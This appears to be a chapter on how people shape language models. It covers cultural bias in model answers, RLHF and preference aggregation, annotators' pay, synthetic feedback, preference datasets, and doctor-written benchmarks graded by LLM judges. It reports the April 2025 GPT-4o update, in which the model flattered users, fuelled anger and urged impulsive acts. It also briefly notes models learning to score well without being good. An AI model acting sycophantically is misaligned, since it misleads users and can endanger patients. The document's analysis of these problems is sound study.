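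*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) refines this finding for newer models. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus against survey results from 40 countries, using the same map, which places each country by how religious and traditional its people are and by how much weight they give to self-expression over security. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers lay on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given a smaller average error of 0.40 units.

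When the prompt named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models evidently hold much information about other societies but don't use it unless prompted. The information has gaps, and Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries with the largest errors. It is also somewhat out of date, since the models' picture of a country matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change.

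Everyday manners seem harder for models than broad values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers 150 situations in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey answers did. Daryani and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mostly preserved the differences between countries. Models may do better on broad values because researchers have published a great deal about the values in the World Values Survey and much less about how people in each country behave at the table or on a bus.

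These results do not reliably predict what a model will write to a patient. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models choices between two defensible actions and found that changing the role, topic or language could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the models remained stable. They also cite a comparison in which a model's answers to a values questionnaire had almost no relation to what the same model wrote about concrete situations. A hospital therefore has to test its drafts directly to know whether they suit its patients.

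Adding a patient's country to the prompt as a remedy can replace one stereotype with another, partly because models tend to give less varied answers than real people in the same population. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that answers moved towards collectivist values, which put family and group before the individual, when the user stated a country. Switching to the user's native language moved Claude further in that direction and Gemini back the other way, and made no significant difference to GPT-5.4. If the dizzy patient mentions that she grew up in Turkey, the system might suggest that she talk it over with her family, even though she has lived alone for thirty years and only wants to know about the tablets.

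### Guest's test of "human-centred"

The objection so far accepts that AI could represent people better. Guest, a cognitive scientist, holds that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work. An alarm clock qualifies because it replaced the knocker-upper, a person who woke workers by tapping at their windows. Attention should go to how the relationship affects people.

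Guest distinguishes three effects that machines can have on people. In replacement, which is neutral, a machine takes over a task without changing people's abilities. Enhancement adds to their abilities, as an abacus improves mental arithmetic. Displacement is harmful because it erodes skill and hides the people who still do part of the work, as when the buyer of a cheap shirt doesn't see the sweatshop workers who made it. Guest classes image generators, chatbots used for companionship and language models that write essays as displacement.

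The calculator example shows a weakness in this scheme. Guest's table lists the calculator as replacement, but the text describes it as probably enhancement for an adult who can already do arithmetic, and displacement for a child who hasn't yet learned to add. Guest allows the categories to overlap and recommends judging case by case, so the inconsistent labels don't invalidate the scheme. They do mean that a tool's effect depends on what the user could do beforehand. Guest doesn't make this allowance for language models, but by the same reasoning, drafted replies might leave a nurse with twenty years' experience as capable as before, while a new graduate might never learn to write a good reply.

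If displacement is harmful by definition, calling the drafts "displacement" assumes that they do harm, when the hospital still needs to find out whether they do. It could have nurses answer some messages without drafts every month and check whether those replies get worse.

Guest also writes that no machine will ever be free of humans in the loop. That is true if the loop includes everyone who wrote the training text, labelled it or programmed the software. But a hospital system that sent every reply without anyone reading it first would then also have humans in the loop, so a patient couldn't conclude from Guest's claim that anyone had checked the reply she received.

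The account is most useful for finding hidden work. Guest's model for this is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a person hidden in the cabinet. At the hospital, the software hides the annotator and is itself hidden behind the nurse, whose name appears under the reply. The label the workshop patient asked for would reveal the software but not the annotator.

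### The people left outside

Guest writes about people hidden inside the system, whereas Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) write about people whom institutions keep out of it. Styles runs Measure, an organisation that helps communities gather evidence about the institutions and technologies that affect them. *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, argues that "a human in the loop" usually means one employee, far from the people a system may harm, who reviews its output after all the important choices have been made.

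They ask who is close enough to a harm to notice it early, whom the institution believes, and when it involves those people. In their experience, the people nearest to a harm tend to spot it first, and institutions dismiss their reports as anecdote until the damage is widespread. They want groups of such people to examine a system from the planning stage on, with the power to pause or redirect it.

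Part of this argument applies well to the hospital. The nurse sees one reply at a time and checks whether it is medically correct. Even when none of fifty replies contains an error the nurse could have corrected, a group of patients reading them together might notice that most say to come in tomorrow morning, which is little use to someone who has no car and loses pay for every hour off work.

But people close to a harm can't always see it. A wrong dose looks like a right one to the person swallowing it. Timing is also a problem, because a group that meets monthly can't stop a message going out tonight. People close to a harm may also disagree, and the essay gives no rule for deciding between them. The group would add something the nurse can't provide, but the hospital would still need the nurse.

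The evidence is thin. About 409 residents of Austin, Texas, took part in five meetings in 2025 and 2026, and Styles and colleagues write that the resulting briefs informed recommendations on the city's AI policy. Attendance alone doesn't show that the residents had an effect, and the paper doesn't name a decision they changed. In a second project, thirteen community organisations are checking AI-written planning documents for stereotypes, omissions and invented facts before using them, but the results are not yet complete. For now, the case rests on the paper's argument and the authors' experience.

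### Real conflicts and apparent ones

Most of the descriptions in the table are compatible. The nurse has limited attention, wants to finish by five, has rights as an employee and can be responsible for what he approves, and a hospital can act on all of these facts. When an engineer means the annotator and a lawyer means the patient, they are talking about different people rather than disagreeing, and only need to say whom they mean. Two disciplines conflict only when they look at the same person and the same facts and recommend things that the hospital can't do together.

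Human factors researchers attribute the nurse's missed error in the sixtieth draft to workload, while moral philosophers hold people responsible. These views are compatible because Aristotle's conditions for responsibility depend on what a person could have known and done, and human factors research can help establish that. If hardly anyone could have caught the error at that pace, a philosopher has grounds to excuse the nurse and consider whether the manager is responsible.

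The difference between a user's goals and a worker's interests is harder to resolve. Suppose tests show that nurses like the drafts and finish sooner, while the nurses' union opposes using them because it expects job cuts. The test results and the union's prediction can both be accurate. More testing won't settle whether the hospital should go ahead, because the dispute is about who gets to decide and who would be harmed.

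Law and culture can also conflict. In some families, relatives expect to hear a serious diagnosis before the patient does. A system that followed this custom would respect something WEIRD models tend to overlook, but it might also disclose a patient's medical record without her consent. The hospital can usually ask her, since her right to privacy lets her share what she likes. Asking doesn't help when her family wants the diagnosis kept from her. The hospital then has to choose, and the law generally favours the patient. Critics of the universal "human" can accept this, because they object to treating one group's habits as everyone's, and people with different habits can still have the same rights.

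How to treat the disagreement between the two annotators about the dizzy patient depends on what they disagreed about. If it was whether the drug can cause dizziness, one of them was wrong, and treating the split as noise would have been reasonable. But there may be no single right answer to which reply sounded kinder, and averaging their judgments would lose the information the company wanted. Researchers already sort questions in roughly this way. For example, Didenko and colleagues describe a collection of moral choices split into 687 scenarios on which annotators largely agree and 680 on which they reach no consensus.

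Agreement is an imperfect guide, though, because annotators from similar backgrounds can all prefer the same reply for reasons that most patients wouldn't share. It is safer to give the annotators the same facts and enough time, then see whether they still disagree. A difference that disappears was probably noise, but if people who have fainted keep choosing the phone call, their preference is information about what patients need.

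The choice between phoning today and standing up slowly raises both sorts of question. Annotators can be mistaken about how likely she is to faint, which is a medical matter, but well-informed people differ on how much risk justifies a day of worry or a wasted trip. A company that stores one label per pair treats the second question as if it were the first sort, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

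## People as the source of training feedback

The company that trains the hospital's model needs many thousands of choices like the one between phoning the clinic and standing up slowly. Such choices are useful because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method in the title, usually shortened to RLHF, uses these choices to train the model. It was central to ChatGPT's success and is now one part of post-training, where it mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

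### From a choice to a trained model

Developers begin with a model that already follows instructions. It writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so annotators couldn't declare a tie, but the researchers reduced every rating to A or B before training. The ratings only compare answers with each other, so if both replies to a dizzy patient give bad advice, the annotator picks the less bad one, and it enters the data as the "chosen" answer.

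Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a single score, so that the answers annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, developers train the LLM by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers to many new prompts. Nobody reads most of these answers. Since an LLM can learn to write answers that score well without being good, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

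A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the LLM on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Both methods usually assume that choices depend on scores according to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, the chance is 90%. Developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

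### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two replies to the dizzy patient. Reply A tells her to phone today, and reply B tells her to stand up slowly. Sixty annotators would choose A nine times in ten, and the other forty would choose B nine times in ten. When the company pools their answers, A's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

| Annotators | Chance of choosing A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
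|---|---|---|
| The 60 who favour A | 90% | about +2.2 |
| The 40 who favour B | 10% | about −2.2 |
| All 100 pooled | 58% | about +0.32 |

The pooled gap doesn't describe any of these people. A hundred annotators who could hardly tell the replies apart would produce the same 58%, and the reward model can't distinguish the two cases because its data doesn't identify who made each choice.

Training can then make the LLM give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, even if the majority is small. Suppose the LLM originally wrote the two replies equally often, and developers give the penalty for drifting a weight of 0.1. The LLM then best balances reward and penalty by writing A about 25 times as often as B (e raised to 0.32/0.1). Patients who resemble the forty would almost always get the reply they like less. A company that had noticed the split could have trained the LLM to ask the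 patient a question first, or to give both pieces of advice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its customers' comparisons of answers. Most of the customers are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Most users gain slightly, while a few lose information they need to afford college, but the comparisons don't record how much depended on each answer.

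The same authors prove that, with plentiful data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the learned scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Under this rule, the top-scoring answer can be one that most annotators like less than another. In an extended version of the example, a reply C tells the patient not to worry, and every annotator now chooses consistently. Sixty annotators rank the replies A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. Reply A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Reply B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score, although A would win if C were not an option.

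The sixty could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and make A win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences, but they don't show that any do. An annotator who doesn't know how the company combines the answers could hardly plan such a lie.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) analyses the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any model could give users and the average satisfaction the trained model gives them. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can grow exponentially as people's choices follow their preferences more closely, and it has no limit for some ways of picking the pairs of answers that people compare. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no other model would beat in head-to-head comparisons, has the best possible worst-case guarantee.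 These results don't measure how satisfied users of an actual chatbot are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest fix, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The ranges showed where the two aims conflicted, and interpreting them cautiously made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving. Developers still have to decide which answer the model should give when people disagree, but they can now see that there is a decision to make.

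### Annotators' work and pay

A small group can do much of the judging. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in an early public dataset from Anthropic, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Companies now often buy this work from vendors that recruit and manage annotators. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones.

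The buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, but annotators can still disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness data agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. Lambert also lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values.

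Pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, listed one platform offering $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance and another offering $24. Both figures are for jobs open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a higher rate for civil rights lawyers. Advertised rates don't account for unpaid hours. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the US, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the problems, along with low wages, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards.

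The better-paid workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one such worker under the name Katya. After she lost marketing work to ChatGPT, she was interviewed by an AI and taken on by Mercor, a company that sells training data. She had to install monitoring software. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and never told her which model she was training.

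Katya wrote questions that users might ask, ideal answers to them, and lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Experts' criteria of this kind have now partly replaced simple comparisons. She liked the job. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. On her next project, she graded chatbot conversations, many with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English.

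### Feedback written by models

Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a comparison by a leading model costs less than a cent. Anthropic introduced the use of models in place of people for this task in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, such as not encouraging violence. People still write the principles. Other developers soon adopted feedback from models, and it is now a standard part of post-training.

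By late 2026, models had replaced people unevenly. Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, because their answers are better than most people can produce in quantity. It is less clear how far models have replaced people in comparing answers. Academic studies often find that feedback from models works about as well as feedback from people, but leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and outsiders don't know what mix they use. Lambert's rule of thumb is that people's judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but share the same bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't remove the shared bias.

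Banerjee and colleagues compared how much a fixed budget improves a model when spent on human or synthetic feedback. At their estimated prices, $100 pays for 76 comparisons made by people or nearly 10,000 made by models. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, then had another LLM compare the results with reference answers. For general helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data made little difference until the budget reached $13,000, at which point human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data didn't combine their strengths.

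An LLM did the grading, so it may have favored outputs from a model that another LLM had taught. To check this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task, and the LLM agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The sample is small, but it makes such bias less likely to explain the whole result. A larger limitation is that the experiment measures average quality. If the cheap data had satisfied the sixty but failed the forty, the win rate wouldn't have shown it.

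### Datasets that record who disagrees

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) kept the information that is lost when feedback is pooled. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to describe themselves and their values, and then talk to 21 models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what counted as good.

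The models date from 2023, but the disagreements between people are still instructive. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose a model that was better for the population on average than the one chosen by a representative group of 100, but worse for people who weren't white.

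PRISM also has gaps. All its participants were English-speaking online workers, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, pointed out another problem, that people can only choose among the answers they are shown. If every reply to someone grieving is secular, the data can't show that some people would have preferred one about faith.

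Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showed them replies that reflected different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. They then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When models wrote four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

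Varying the candidate answers made preferences much easier to learn. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original answers from 21 models, training barely moved a model towards a chosen set of values. With the varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both stood in for the annotators and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the training methods can learn a consistent preference, but it doesn't show that they served any actual group of people well.

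Zhang and colleagues used varied candidate answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM and Anthropic's early dataset had only one annotator per prompt, so they cannot reveal a sixty-to-forty split in preferences on a given prompt.

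### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Once a chatbot is in use, its users can supply unpaid feedback. ChatGPT lets them give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a comment, or compare two versions. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Three-quarters had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 29% had written a comment. The commenters mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% of the commenters had heard back from OpenAI.

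Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that feedback buttons narrow what people say. Each user gives feedback alone, on one answer at a time, and can't discuss that feedback with others or revise it later. People who don't use the chatbot can't give feedback at all. At the hospital, the nurse might have a thumbs-down button beside each draft, but the dizzy patient wouldn't. The nurse's click wouldn't show whether the draft was wrong, too long or just cold, and the nurse couldn't use the button to ask whether the hospital should be drafting replies to frightened patients at all.

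The survey is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Its respondents were early users, mostly young men, and Cooper and Zafiroglu had no second interface for comparison. People who comment on software may care mainly about performance, whatever the buttons look like. The limits on who can respond, and to what, are visible in the design, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on the survey.

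### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already conceded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". For example, a patient who reads that her dizziness is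 nothing to worry about may well press thumbs-up, and she is unlikely to change her rating if she faints the next morning.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users, whose feedback came as numbers, over the testers, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good.

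This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode doesn't prove that user ratings ruin a model. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The case does show that user approval can't serve as the check on a model that has learned to seek it.

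### Learning from reasons

An annotator's choice between two replies can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other, which the annotator preferred, is longer and asks what the two words mean. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive, but a program given only the choice might infer that people like detail.

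Bell and colleagues used an LLM to turn such written reasons into general principles, group similar ones, summarise each group, and keep those that best predicted annotators' choices. They added principles from PRISM, whose participants had described in their own words how an AI should behave. They compared the resulting short constitution, or list of principles, with one that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who read both, 41 preferred the new one for their own use.

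It's hard to attribute this result to the written reasons, because the new constitution also included the PRISM principles. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it, and those themes are much more common in PRISM's general statements than in the annotators' reasons. A fairer test of the reasons would have left the PRISM principles out. The advantage also disappeared when other participants rated the principles one by one. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions only as candidates that the people concerned should discuss and approve before a developer uses them.

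Reasons would still help with the dizzy patient. She might choose the same reply because she once fainted on the stairs or because the other reply was too long, and the company could learn about her risk only from the first reason. Community Alignment includes reasons for 44% of its comparisons, so developers can test how much the reasons add. But writing reasons takes longer, and people can be wrong about why they chose as they did.

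### Is giving a preference a form of participation?

One can argue that giving feedback is a form of participation. PRISM's participants agreed to take part, picked their own topics and judged by their own standards, unlike people whose old forum posts were used for training. Their choices also matter, since changing who gave the feedback in the simulated panels changed whom the chosen model served. The task took 70 minutes on average and required no expertise, so a patient with two jobs and no time for meetings could do it. Clicking may seem a poor way to express an opinion, but so is marking a ballot, which counts as participation.

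Voters, however, know what they are voting on, how officials will count the votes and who won, and they can campaign. Katya didn't know whose model she was training, and the annotator who compares replies about dizziness doesn't learn how the company weighed his answer or whether it made any difference. Cooper and Zafiroglu add that people who rate outputs never get to discuss what the technology is for. Even Kirk and colleagues call participation through feedback "thin", because the people who provide it don't usually share in the profits, and they write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard".

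Whether people who give feedback are participating depends on whose judgement they are giving. An annotator who applies a client's instructions does skilled work for the client but has no say of his own, so this isn't participation. Someone who gives her own view does participate, but only weakly if others choose the question and don't have to explain the result to her. The hospital could do better with little effort by asking patients to compare draft replies, then telling them how it counted their answers and what it changed. Patients would still be choosing only between replies that the hospital had decided to offer. This limitation is one reason some developers have begun asking the public about the rules a model should follow.

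## Domain experts who write the examples and the tests

Suppose that both replies to the dizzy patient leave out the warning about fainting. The annotator picks the one he prefers, but his choice doesn't record the omission, and the patient can't see it either. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction gives the reader no sign that anything is missing. Only someone who already knows what the answer should include will notice.

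Domain experts can supply that knowledge by writing model answers for an LLM to learn from or be graded against, or by writing grading criteria that state what a good answer must contain. Besides judging whether an answer is correct, they can judge whether it is acceptable in their profession. For example, a lawyer may know the answer to a stranger's question and still think that a chatbot shouldn't give it.

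### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a public test of health answers, contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of grading criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria. Language models wrote most of the conversations to fit kinds of situations that doctors had listed.

Each criterion carries points, which can be negative. An invented list for the dizzy patient might look like this:

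| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains when to seek urgent help | +8 |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | +5 |
| Uses words that a lay reader can follow | +3 |
| Tells her to stop the drug before a clinician has looked at the case | −8 |

A perfect reply earns 16 points. A reply that explains in plain words when to seek help, but doesn't ask about other medicines, earns 11, or 69%. If it also tells her to stop the drug, its score drops to 3 points, or 19%.

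Doctors would need a long time to check thousands of answers this way for every new model, so another language model, called an LLM judge, grades them instead. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and a criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), corrected on 22 September, gives these scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
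|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (34 criteria that several doctors validated) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians' work) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main test, it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The scores OpenAI reported in 2025, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for GPT-5's thinking version, didn't include this adjustment, so lower scores since then don't mean that models have got worse.

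OpenAI believes the main test is approaching "a noise ceiling", where differences in score reflect inconsistent grading more than better answers, and recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models. The gap between 58 on the main test and 95 on Consensus may partly reflect things that one doctor wanted and another wouldn't have asked for, since models already do nearly everything that several doctors agreed was essential. The Consensus criteria may also be easier to meet.

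### What a judge can check

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench and compared it with doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors 55% to 75% of the time, the same range in which doctors agreed with one another. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) finds a similar pattern elsewhere. LLM judges reached agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 (1 is perfect) on structured work such as extracting facts from records, but only 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where doctors' agreement with each other was also modest.

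Developers can also combine several judges into a jury. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a medical study in which a jury of three models exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians. However, agreement between the clinicians was low. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the jury scored 0.47 in the same study and the clinicians 0.43.

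DeLucia and colleagues had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete, using 540 answers that clinicians had marked for omissions and 1,281 HealthBench conversations. They measured how often a model would rank a complete answer above an incomplete one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The results ranged from 49% to 66%, excluding one set-up whose results the researchers considered inflated. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the models would have saved them almost no work.

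When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. A developer who compared only their verdicts would count all these cases as agreement. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning against lifting weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The judge missed that and asked for a mention of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

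The excluded set-up most resembles HealthBench's own grading. When given the doctors' criteria for each conversation, the judges scored 85% to 93%. But DeLucia and colleagues had used another LLM with those same criteria to decide which answers counted as complete, so high scores were almost guaranteed. On the other dataset, where the judges had to write the criteria themselves, they scored 50% or 51%. This suggests that LLM judges are much better at applying doctors' criteria than at writing their own, although the circular scoring weakens the evidence. The strongest of the three judges was GPT-5 Mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

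Results in law are also mixed. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an LLM judge's ratings of legal reasoning in 50 cases correlated well with those of four experts (0.71). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that LLM judges often disagreed on the same document while the expert's assessments stayed stable, though it used only 30 documents.

*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against doctors separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of the eleven criteria. At the hospital, a judge might reliably detect whether a reply includes the clinic's phone number but be poor at telling whether "come in tomorrow" is soon enough.

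### When doctors disagree

If doctors can't agree on whether a reply meets a criterion, it may be unclear what a score based on their criteria measures. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the HealthBench doctors. In 22.5% of cases, doctors who had assessed the same reply against the same criterion disagreed. Usually only two had assessed it, so a disagreement was often one against one.

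Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the doctors' marks, and differences between doctors accounted for 2.4%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement, so a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors don't explain it.

Some of that disagreement is avoidable. The odds that doctors disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. For example, two doctors might disagree about whether the dizzy patient should phone today because her message doesn't list her other medicines. Writing fuller test cases would help only a little, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

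Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly because an answer that everybody passes can't produce a split, but the pattern remained in a stricter analysis. A hospital that mainly wants to keep dangerous drafts away from patients can therefore use doctors' criteria despite the disagreement, which is a bigger problem for a company that ranks two good models by a difference of one point.

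### Twelve weeks with a teaching chatbot

Few developers can recruit 262 doctors, and *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team managed with far fewer experts. From June to August 2025, Szymanski worked inside a team of three developers at a private US university who were building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours, read its messages and interviewed the developers and experts. The experts included consultants at the university's teaching centre, who already gave this advice in person.

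The developers wanted "gold standard" conversations for training the model and judging its answers. They abandoned the idea of recording real consultations because it would have required consent, might have put lecturers off and could have damaged the trust that consultations depend on. Instead, they staged a few conversations with four participants. The transcripts were full of fillers and short replies, and didn't resemble the way people type to a chatbot.

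Next the team built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem and an expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working at their own pace, produced more than 130 dialogues. These were useful for testing but too few and too similar for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team did not have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them.

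The developers also needed criteria for an LLM judge. They drafted some from online guides to good practice but found the draft generic. One developer guessed that the team could reach six out of ten alone and nine with experts' help. Two experts at each of three 90-minute workshops edited the draft and compared the judge's scores with their own opinions. They found disagreements and reworded criteria, but their edits stayed small because they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether the new wording changed its scores. Some kept slipping into assessing the chatbot instead of the criteria.

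Finally, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. For each rating, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. The team soon found this too tedious for the experts, so the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, although small changes to the prompt could still alter the scores.

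| Step | Expert judgement the team wanted | What the team used |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | Real consultations | Experts' typed advice to a simulated lecturer |
| Training data | Dialogues with experts | 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them |
| Criteria | Experts' own standards | The developers' draft with experts' edits |
| Ratings | Experts' scores | Developers' scores and an LLM judge's |

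Each substitution was reasonable given the time and money available. Together, they meant that the judge was tuned partly to the ratings of developers imitating experts, and it graded a chatbot trained on imitations of experts' dialogues. If the developers misunderstood something in the workshops, their ratings and the judge's could have agreed and both been wrong. Nobody knows whether this happened. The study covered one team, ended before deployment and had no version with more expert input for comparison.

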